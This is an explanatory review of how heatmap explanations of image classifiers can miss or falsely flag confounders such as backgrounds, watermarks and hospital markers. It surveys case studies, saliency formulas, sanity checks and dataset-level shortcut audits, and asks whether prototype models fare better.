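# Confounded heatmap explanations of image classifiers, and whether prototype models avoid them

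## What does it mean for an explanation to be confounded?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as a bird species or a diagnosis. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from those numbers, so researchers have built tools that explain single decisions. The most common tool for images is the heatmap, which gives each region or pixel of the input a score for its importance to the classifier's output, usually shown as colour over the photograph. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists five classic methods for producing heatmaps.

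Heatmaps matter most when a classifier may have learned the wrong thing. Training pictures contain features that correlate with the label but have no stable connection to it, such as a watermark or the lake behind a duck. A heatmap should highlight such a feature if the classifier uses it and leave it unmarked otherwise, but heatmaps can fail at both. Prototype models, which classify a picture by comparing its parts with stored parts of training pictures, were developed partly to address these failures. "Confounded explanation" can mean several different faults, which need different fixes.

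### From pixels to class scores

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Most experiments on this subject use a convolutional network, which slides small learned templates across the grid and records how well each template matches at each position. The record for one template is called a feature map. Further layers apply more templates to the feature maps, so early layers respond to edges and patches of colour and later ones to larger patterns. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps, keeping the rough location of a match but discarding its exact position, as *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) explains. The last layers turn the resulting maps into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

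*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a bird classifier that reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a few hundred numbers. One step along the grid corresponds to 32 pixels in the photograph, but a cell's receptive field, the part of the input image that can influence it, is far larger than a 32-pixel square. It is therefore wrong to read each cell as a description of its own square alone.

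Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the arithmetic. For a simple chain of layers, where layer *l* has templates *k*ₗ wide and moves them *s*ₗ positions at a time, the width of the receptive field is

*r* = 1 + Σ (*k*ₗ − 1) · *s*₁ · *s*₂ · … · *s*ₗ₋₁

With two layers of three-wide templates moved one position at a time, each cell can draw on a region 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels wide. A layer that moves its templates in larger steps multiplies the contribution of every later layer, so the width grows quickly. It is 212 pixels for VGG-16, a widely used network from 2014, and 483 pixels for ResNet-50, from 2015. In ResNet-50, even a corner cell of the grid can draw on the entire 224-pixel photograph.

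Some pixels in a receptive field count more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, so the effective field is only a fraction of the theoretical one. A cell over a bird's head therefore mostly reflects the head. But water near the edge of the picture can still change the cell's values, and a map stretched from a 7 by 7 grid to the size of the photograph doesn't show that influence.

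### Confounders and reliance

The standard test case for backgrounds is Waterbirds, a dataset from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues' *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier must sort the birds into waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) and landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Researchers still use the dataset. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), for example, includes a version of the task in which a vision-language model receives an explicit instruction in the prompt to ignore the background.

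The water is a confounder, meaning an image feature that goes with the label in the training data but has no stable connection to it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that also uses the waterbirds example, distinguishes confounders that come from the world, since real waterbirds do spend time on water, from those that come from how the pictures were collected, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. The survey also cautions that the word has a different meaning in causal theory, where a confounder is a common cause of two things. By that definition, the bird's own characteristics would be the confounder, because they determine both where it lives and what it is. Much of machine learning instead uses the word for the misleading feature, as does the literature on heatmaps and prototypes.

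Whether a feature is a confounder depends on the task. If the task were to sort pictures by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the confounder. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how researchers justify calling a correlation spurious and found that very few used a formal causal definition. Most appealed to relevance to the task, to whether the correlation would hold on new data, to what a human would use, or to harm. So a heatmap can at best show that the classifier uses a feature, and a person has to judge whether that feature is a confounder.

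Reliance, by contrast, is a fact about the classifier. A classifier relies on a feature if changing only that feature changes its output. An intervention test checks this directly by adding, removing or swapping the feature and measuring the change in output. For example, to test whether a classifier relies on the lake behind a mallard, one can paste the mallard onto a forest background and compare the scores for the two images. Bell and Wang point out that machine-learning researchers usually cannot intervene on the world behind their data, which they receive as a fixed dataset. But anyone with access to the classifier can intervene as often as they like by giving it edited images.

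Accuracy figures can also be evidence of reliance, though less direct. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, and it classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly, on an average weighted to match the training mix. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, its accuracy was 60.0%. Failures on waterbirds on land barely lower the average because those pictures make up little more than 1% of the mix. The gap between groups could also arise because some birds are harder to classify. A version that they stopped training early gives stronger evidence. It averaged 93.8% but got 6.7% on its worst combination. In a two-way choice, a classifier that merely had trouble with those birds would score near 50% on them, and one that always answered "landbird" would average only about 77%. It is therefore difficult to get 6.7% alongside such a high average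 without following the background.

Ordinary training does not discourage a classifier from relying on a confounder, because it minimises average error over the examples regardless of which features the classifier uses. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, argue that a network trained this way will favour the background when it tracks the label closely and is the easier feature to learn. The Waterbirds dataset has a planted confounder, which experimenters insert on purpose so that they know the right explanation. Planting a feature guarantees only that it correlates with the label, so a test is still needed to show whether a given classifier relies on it.

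Intervention tests answer the question directly, but someone has to suspect the lake before swapping it. *Navigating Shortcuts* criticizes all tests that alter the input because they generally need an expert who already knows what to alter. A heatmap can highlight the lake without anyone suspecting it first, which is useful if the highlighting is reliable.

### What a heatmap owes its reader

Most heatmaps are post-hoc explanations. A separate procedure computes them after training, and they play no part in the classifier's decision. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must differ from it somewhere, and the user does not know where. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends building models that people can follow instead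 of trying to explain opaque ones.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the classifier computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They wrote about language models, but the distinction applies equally to images. Like Rudin, they expect every explanation to fail somewhere. Unlike her, they conclude that because a critic can always find a counterexample, researchers should measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than ask whether it is faithful.

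Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because highlighted punctuation would signal an error. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. So neither user satisfaction nor better user performance is evidence of faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg would measure faithfulness without any human judgement.

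A heatmap can be treated as a claim about which regions affect the classifier's output, and tested by intervention. Erasing the regions it scores highest should change the output, while erasing those it scores lowest should not. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to the written reasoning of models that take both pictures and text.

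### Four situations under one word

Return to the mallard on its lake. An intervention test settles the row of the table below, and the heatmap supplies the column.

| | Heatmap marks the water | Heatmap marks only the bird |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier relies on the water** | Confounded model, faithful explanation | Miss: confounded model, confounded explanation |
| **Classifier does not rely on the water** | False alarm: sound model, confounded explanation | Sound model, faithful explanation |

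A confounded model relies on a confounder. A confounded explanation gives the wrong answer about whether it does. Either can occur without the other.

Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a mallard on a lake "waterbird", but switches to "landbird" when the mallard is moved to a forest. If the heatmap for the original picture highlights the lake, it is correct, because the classifier relies on the lake even though the lake is not what makes a mallard a waterbird. The classifier, not the heatmap, needs fixing, with different data or different training. An evaluation that rewards heatmaps for highlighting the bird would give this accurate heatmap a low score, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg object to scoring explanations against human labels of what ought to matter.

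A heatmap can also raise a false alarm by highlighting background that makes no difference to the classifier's score. A developer who trusts it may discard a good classifier or spend weeks fixing a fault that it does not have. Rudin describes a close analogue outside images. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded from the simple model that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin does not claim to know that COMPAS ignores race, only that ProPublica's model could not show that it uses race. Heatmaps can produce the same error in other ways, which depend on how each method computes its scores.

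A miss is the reverse case, in which the forest flips the label but the heatmap highlights the bird. This is probably the worst combination in practice, because the heatmap looks right and nobody has a reason to investigate. There is some evidence that it happens on Waterbirds. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) scored classifiers on how well their heatmaps matched the bird and on their accuracy when the usual pairings of bird and background were swapped. The classifier with the best-matching heatmaps had the worst accuracy on the swapped pictures. Overall, the two measures were almost unrelated (R² of 0.08 on swapped pictures and 0.004 on the usual pairings, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation). Low accuracy on swapped pictures can have causes other than reliance on the background, so this result doesn't prove that a miss occurred,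 but it suggests that a heatmap on the bird offers little reassurance.

The table records only location, but a heatmap can mark the right region and leave open which property of that region mattered. If it highlights a gull's breast, the classifier may be responding to the feathers, the outline, or just a large patch of white, which many landbirds also have. Rudin gives an extreme example in which the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a husky. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, notes that colour and contrast can belong to the whole picture, so heatmaps usually do not highlight them directly. Participants who saw heatmaps mentioned legs, tails and bellies more often, and colour and background less often, than participants who did not. If the classifier relies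 on overall colour, a heatmap may therefore make people less likely to notice.

The table also simplifies how real classifiers behave. They often rely on both the bird and the water, in proportions that vary from picture to picture. Intervention tests and heatmaps then show matters of degree, so researchers have to choose thresholds for how large a change counts as reliance and how much colour counts as highlighting. Two studies of the same method can report different rates of false alarms and misses simply because they chose different thresholds.

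### Where prototype models come in

A prototype model scores an image by its similarity to learned prototypes, usually parts of training images. In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the explanation is that a bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like that sparrow's. Chen and colleagues proposed the design because they believed post-hoc pictures do not explain how a network reaches its decision, whereas a prototype model computes its scores from the same comparisons it shows the user.

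If that works as intended, it should help with misses and false alarms, because no separate procedure produces the explanation. It might also help with the gull's breast, because a matching example gives more information than a highlighted region. However, a model whose explanations reveal confounders doesn't necessarily avoid them. A model that compares parts could still store a patch of lake as its prototype of a waterbird, and it would then be as confounded as any other. The hope is that a person would see the lake among the prototypes and object.

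Rudin's case for interpretable models rests on the hope that they will reveal confounding. Her example is an X-ray classifier that had picked up on the word "portable", which marked the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. She wrote that this problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing, and argue that such models should face the same tests of faithfulness as post-hoc methods. Receptive fields are one reason for caution. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) argue that the prototypes in earlier models of this kind depend on the entire image, even though the explanation displays only a small patch. The explanation could then show a patch of feathers when the lake also affected the comparison.

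## When have heatmaps exposed a classifier that relied on the wrong cue?

Heatmaps are known for exposing confounded classifiers because of a handful of cases, most published between 2016 and 2021. Researchers planted the confounder in some of these cases and found it by accident in others, in data that many people had already used. The cases also differ in whether anyone confirmed the highlighted cue with an intervention test.

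### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known example is a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it to have this flaw, as they explain in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then fitted a simple statistical model (logistic regression) to the output of an early layer of Inception, a network Google had already trained. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

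The researchers made the heatmaps with their own method, LIME, which fits a simple model to imitate the classifier on images similar to a given picture, then highlights the regions that most influence the simple model. To test whether the maps helped, they recruited 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The students first saw ten predictions without maps. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with it. Of the 27 students, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or background as a possible cue. After they saw the same ten pictures with heatmaps, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

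The shift was large, but the test was easy. Nearly half the students had the answer before they saw any heatmap, helped by two errors that hinted at it strongly, and no control group looked at the ten pictures twice without heatmaps. Researchers later ran controlled tests without such hints. The evidence that the classifier relied on the wrong cue came from how Ribeiro and colleagues had built it and from its answers on the 60 extra photographs, not from editing pictures. That evidence is probably enough for such a crude model.

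Backgrounds also mislead models far larger than the wolf classifier. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports Waterbirds results for three general-purpose models with no training on the task. CLIP and SAM3 scored 31.5% and 38.0% on their worst combination of bird and background. Qwen3-VL, which was instructed to ignore the background, scored 70.6% on its worst combination and 86.5% overall, though a bias towards one label could explain part of this gap. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 74.9% on its worst combination when the training set contained the few pictures that break the usual pairing of bird and background, and 33.4% when it did not.

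The same work also adapts the intervention test into a training method to fix the problem. A small network learns from 287 labelled pictures to separate bird from background, a second network fills the hole left by the bird, and the classifier trains on birds pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds. Although the original training data had no pictures that broke the usual pairing of bird and background, the classifier reached about 92% accuracy on the worst combination, 13.1 percentage points above the next-best method. This work didn't need a heatmap because the background was already a known suspect.

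### A tag on the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. Both recognised horses well by the usual test scores, so nobody suspected a problem.

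To see why, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the score for a class and passes that score backwards through the model, sharing it out at each layer, until it reaches the pixels. The share that goes to unit *i* is

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) · *R*ⱼ

where *R*ⱼ is the relevance already assigned to unit *j* in the layer above and *z*ᵢⱼ is the amount that *i* contributed to *j*. A unit that supplied 30% of the input to *j* gets 30% of *j*'s relevance. The pixel scores at the end add up to the class score.

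On a photograph of a horse and rider, the network's heatmap covered the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap concentrated on the lower left corner, where a small tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and the tags were distinctive of that category. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the dataset's pictures came from an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, where the horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark. It also reports that the winning method on this benchmark recognised boats by the water and trains by the rails.

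Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" dropped considerably, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Because they both removed and added the cue, and compared two classifiers, this evidence is about as clean as any in this literature. They suspected the tag because of the heatmap. Accuracy on the benchmark's test pictures could not have revealed the problem, because those pictures came from the same crawl and carried the same tags. Researchers call such behaviour a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was reading his questioners' faces.

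A follow-up, *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), is less convincing. It describes a VGG-16 network trained on the same photographs and a version of LRP that gives each pixel a range of scores instead of one. The tag scored high even at the 5th percentile, near the bottom of the range, which the paper treats as confirmation of the Clever Hans effect. But a narrow range only means that the explanation is stable, and removing the tag barely affected the network that Lapuschkin and colleagues tested. Perhaps the two networks learned different things from the same pictures, or perhaps the later map was wrong about the tag. Testing the VGG-16 network on pictures with the tag cut out would settle it.

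A person had to go through maps one at a time to find the tag, which is impractical for thousands of pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It computes an LRP map for every picture in a category, shrinks the maps to a common small size, and groups similar maps with a standard clustering technique. The clustering also yields a list of numbers called eigenvalues, and a big jump in the list indicates that the groups are well separated and the category deserves a closer look. A person then inspects only a few groups.

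SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps into four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other surroundings of riding. The other two centred on the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. These two presumably reflect the same reliance on the tag, split because the tag's position varies with the picture's shape.

SpRAy's more impressive find was in the deep network, which had looked sound on horses. The network accepts only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the edges of the others when preparing the data. In aeroplane photographs the padding was usually plain blue, and SpRAy isolated a group of aeroplane heatmaps that concentrated on this border. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye and missed it. When they changed the padding method, the network's output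 changed strongly. Neither the tag nor the padding was a planted confounder.

### Hospitals in the X-rays

Medical images made the problem look urgent, though heatmaps played a smaller part in exposing it there than their prominence suggests. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospitals, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and tested them on X-rays from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

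The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Knowing the hospital doesn't help when all the patients come from the same one, and the same network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH.

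Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the confounder. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and changed only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
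| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and, broadly, the worse it did on images from elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the pattern, which doesn't depend on heatmaps, is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a cue.

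Zech and colleagues' heatmaps highlight a metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray. The maps come from a network trained to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for 99.95% of NIH X-rays, and not from the pneumonia network. They therefore show how a network can recognise a hospital, but it is an inference that the pneumonia network used the same token. Even in the hospital network's maps, the token stands out only after the image's average score is subtracted. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would have left the confounder almost intact.

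Another network could tell without error whether an image came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards. The researchers had to look through the images by hand to notice that the two used scanners from different makers, and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours and distinctive text, including a label for portable scanners (the cue in Rudin's example).

The same fault was especially likely in early COVID-19 classifiers. Many groups trained them on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such classifiers to audit them. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, taken from publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the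 NIH. Their second took both positive and negative X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, which they expected to make shortcuts less likely. Other researchers later retrained a prototype model on the COVID-19 data.

DeGrave and colleagues report that when they trained on each dataset and tested on the other, AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 in one direction and from 0.992 to 0.76 in the other. Simpler models showed the same gap. So did a version that counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so a difference in labelling probably doesn't explain the drop.

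The drop showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the cause. To find it, they used Expected Gradients, which gradually blends reference images into the real one and adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often they also highlighted the left/right markers, arrows, the edges of the image or the diaphragm.

These confounders were found in existing data, and DeGrave and colleagues tested two of them by editing X-rays. They first swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative patient's predicted chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. The positive patient's predicted odds fell from roughly 22,000 to 1 to 79 to 1, still a confident positive. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive score as much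 as the marker did, and only 4 raised the negative score more. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the predicted chance from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested the classifiers without heatmaps, by training image-generating networks to turn negative X-rays into plausible positives and vice versa. The networks altered the lungs, as a radiologist would hope, but they also added and removed markers and changed the borders. In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave said the altered images typically fooled the classifiers. This fits the other evidence, but because the networks changed many things at once, the test can't show how much each one mattered.

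The heatmaps could also reveal shortcuts that a test at a new hospital would miss. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets, so a classifier that relied on it would keep part of its score when tested on the other dataset. Some of the remaining 0.70 or 0.76 may itself come from shortcuts, which is why DeGrave and colleagues warn that external testing alone may not be enough.

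Some public COVID-19 data also contained whole-image cues, which heatmaps seldom highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one suspected cue. They could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and by contrast in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. These results describe the datasets, not any particular diagnostic model.

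### From single maps to whole datasets

Janizek told his department at the University of Washington (Allen School, 2021) that a classifier may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, but that the problems become clear only across many. SpRAy was an earlier way to address this, but it relies on a person to decide which groups of heatmaps look suspicious and does not measure how much a classifier relies on a cue.

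*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) measures a classifier's reliance on the wrong cue with a method called OSCAR. Suppose a classifier is meant to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of faces but may be using gender instead. OSCAR uses three models: the classifier under audit, a reference model trained for the same task on data with a better balance of men and women, and a model trained to predict gender. Each model produces a heatmap for every test picture. OSCAR divides each heatmap into regions, ranks the regions by average score, and takes each region's median rank over all the pictures, which gives one ranking per model.

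OSCAR compares the audited model with the gender model using a partial correlation, because hair might matter to both and make a direct comparison misleading. It predicts each model's ranking of the regions from the reference model's ranking, then correlates the prediction errors. A high value means that the audited model and the gender model depart from the reference in the same regions. To judge whether a value could arise by chance, Achara and colleagues shuffled the regions 10,000 times.

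They created the correlations by choosing which training pictures to include. For the hair task they used 4,975 blond women, 4,975 non-blond men and 25 pictures of each of the other two combinations. They did the same with sex and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays, and created a similar imbalance between sex and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As they added more pictures that broke the pattern, the partial correlations fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces.

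The significance test probably overstates significance, because its shuffling treats every region as independent. The maps came from Grad-CAM, which works on a network's coarse final grid, and for a ResNet-50 that grid has only 49 cells. Stretching those cells over a larger number of regions makes neighbouring regions resemble each other. The steady fall in correlation as the data became more balanced is better evidence.

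A network can carry information about a confounder without using it for its decision. Achara and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could read gender from the hair model's internal features. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.982 when the hair model was trained on the most skewed dataset and 0.972 when it was trained on the balanced one, although the balanced model was far more accurate on its worst group.

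They also used OSCAR's maps to turn down the regions tied to gender or sex, and turn up those tied to the task, just before the network's last step. They tuned the strengths on separate test pictures. For comparison, they repeated this with the same weights moved to the wrong places. The figures are accuracies on the combination of label and attribute that the network classified worst.

| | No change | Weights from OSCAR | Misplaced weights (average) |
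|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| X-rays, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

For faces and ResNet-50, this is good evidence that the maps had found regions that matter, although strong settings can reverse a region's contribution instead of just removing it. On X-rays there was almost nothing to gain. Achara and colleagues suggest that fluid around the lungs has no fixed location, and that the signs of a patient's sex may be spread over the whole picture. OSCAR also assumes that the pictures line up, so that a given region shows roughly the same thing in each. This holds for cropped faces but much less for birds.

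A single ranking averaged over a dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some pictures. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the same three-model comparison separately on each picture. The partial correlation is a sum of contributions from the regions, so each picture yields one map of the regions that increase the match with the attribute model and another for the match with the reference model. The method joins the two maps and groups the pictures by them, using either K-means, which puts each picture in one group, or non-negative matrix factorisation, which lets a picture belong to several.

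They applied this to five datasets, including Waterbirds, faces and chest X-rays, and to two kinds of network. The groups differed in where the shortcut lay and how often the classifier erred, so an auditor could start with the groups that accounted for a large share of the errors. Masking the task regions substantially reduced accuracy, which indicates that those maps had found something the classifiers needed. Suppressing the shortcut regions while amplifying the task regions generally narrowed the gaps between groups of pictures, and the group maps guided this best for most datasets and networks. The maps need careful reading because some highlighted regions are places that both the audited model and the attribute model neglect. A region counts as part of the shortcut when both models rank it higher than the reference model would predict, or when both rank it lower.

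Both of these methods require someone to have already named an attribute and labelled it in each picture. They suit an auditor who is worried that a classifier relies on sex or a known type of background. They would not have helped find the blue padding around the aeroplanes, which nobody had thought of before SpRAy found it.

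## Why can a heatmap highlight something the classifier does not use?

When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of the horse pictures, the classifier's score for "horse" fell, so the heatmap had correctly highlighted the tag. Cutting out a highlighted region doesn't always lower the score. To save computation, most heatmap methods measure something other than the effect of removing a region, such as the effect of a tiny change to each pixel. A false alarm occurs when that quantity is large for a region the classifier doesn't rely on, and how this happens depends on the method's formula.

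### How the main methods compute their scores

The simplest heatmap shows the input gradient. If *S*(*x*) is the classifier's score for a class on picture *x*, then pixel *j* gets

*g*ⱼ = ∂*S*/∂*x*ⱼ

which is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. But it only describes tiny changes. Suppose the score for "gull" rises with the amount of white on the breast and then levels off. For a very white gull the gradient is zero, even though the white patch produced the score.

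Integrated gradients gets around this by adding up gradients along a path. It starts from a baseline picture *b*, usually all black, and turns it into the real picture in small steps:

IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ⱼ d*t*

The pixel scores then add up to *S*(*x*) − *S*(*b*), a property called completeness. Expected Gradients, which DeGrave and colleagues used on X-rays, averages the result over many baselines. Gradient times input, a cruder method, multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient at the real picture.

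Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) shares out the class score backwards from layer to layer. Most of these networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If such a network has no added constants, a common version of LRP gives exactly gradient times input, although the two methods look quite different. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) recount this result in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

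Grad-CAM works on the network's last grid of cells instead of on pixels. For each feature map *A*ᵏ it averages the gradient over all *Z* cells, then uses the averages to weight the maps, and keeps only positive values:

*a*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*S*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ  and  heatmap = max(0, Σₖ *a*ₖ *A*ᵏ)

Averaging the gradients can by itself make Grad-CAM highlight a cell the classifier ignores. For example, a feature map might have two cells with values 2 and 5, and the classifier's score might rise with the first cell at a rate of 1 and not depend on the second. The gradients are then 1 and 0, and their average is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies each value by this average and scores the cells 1 and 2.5, so the ignored cell gets the higher score. This particular error can't occur in networks such as ResNet-50, because they average each map over the whole grid before the final step, which gives every cell of a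 map the same gradient.

LIME and SHAP need only the classifier's outputs. LIME divides the picture into regions, makes many copies with random regions blanked out, and finds the weights *w* that minimise

Σ π(*z*) · [*S*(*z*) − *w*₀ − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*z*ⱼ]²

Here *z*ⱼ is 1 if region *j* is visible in a copy and 0 if it is blank, the outer sum runs over the copies, and π(*z*) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The weight *w*ⱼ is region *j*'s score.

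SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It averages how much the score changes when region *j* joins a set *T* of regions that are already visible:

φⱼ = Σ_T [|*T*|! (*p* − |*T*| − 1)! / *p*!] · [*v*(*T* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*T*)]

where *p* is the number of regions and *v*(*T*) is the expected score when only the regions in *T* are known. With 49 regions, the sum for each one has about 280 trillion terms, so software has to approximate it. To compute *v*(*T*), someone also has to decide what to put in place of the missing regions, and that decision turns out to matter a great deal.

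### Maps that redraw the picture's edges

Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU unit on the way back through the network. The resulting maps look sharp and tend to trace the object neatly. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on the classifier at all.

Researchers took Inception v3, a network trained on the photo collection ImageNet, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back toward the input. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map of what it uses should look different. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change. The maps from guided backpropagation and from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, did not, however much of the network the researchers randomized. Smaller networks trained on handwritten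 digits and pictures of clothing behaved the same way.

The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than guessing on new pictures. The guided backpropagation heatmaps changed somewhat this time, but on a handwritten zero they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no classifier and no training. To see why edges appear, they analysed a network with one convolutional layer. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the template's weights and on which neighbouring units are active. The same units are active across a patch of even colour, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the set of active units changes, and the gradient changes with it. This happens whatever the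 weights are. They suggest only tentatively that the same holds for deeper networks.

A heatmap method that mostly redraws edges has a serious fault for someone looking for confounders. A watermark or a printed hospital marker has strong edges, so the method would highlight it whether or not the classifier uses it. Heatmaps have also highlighted a planted confounder for a classifier that never saw it in training.

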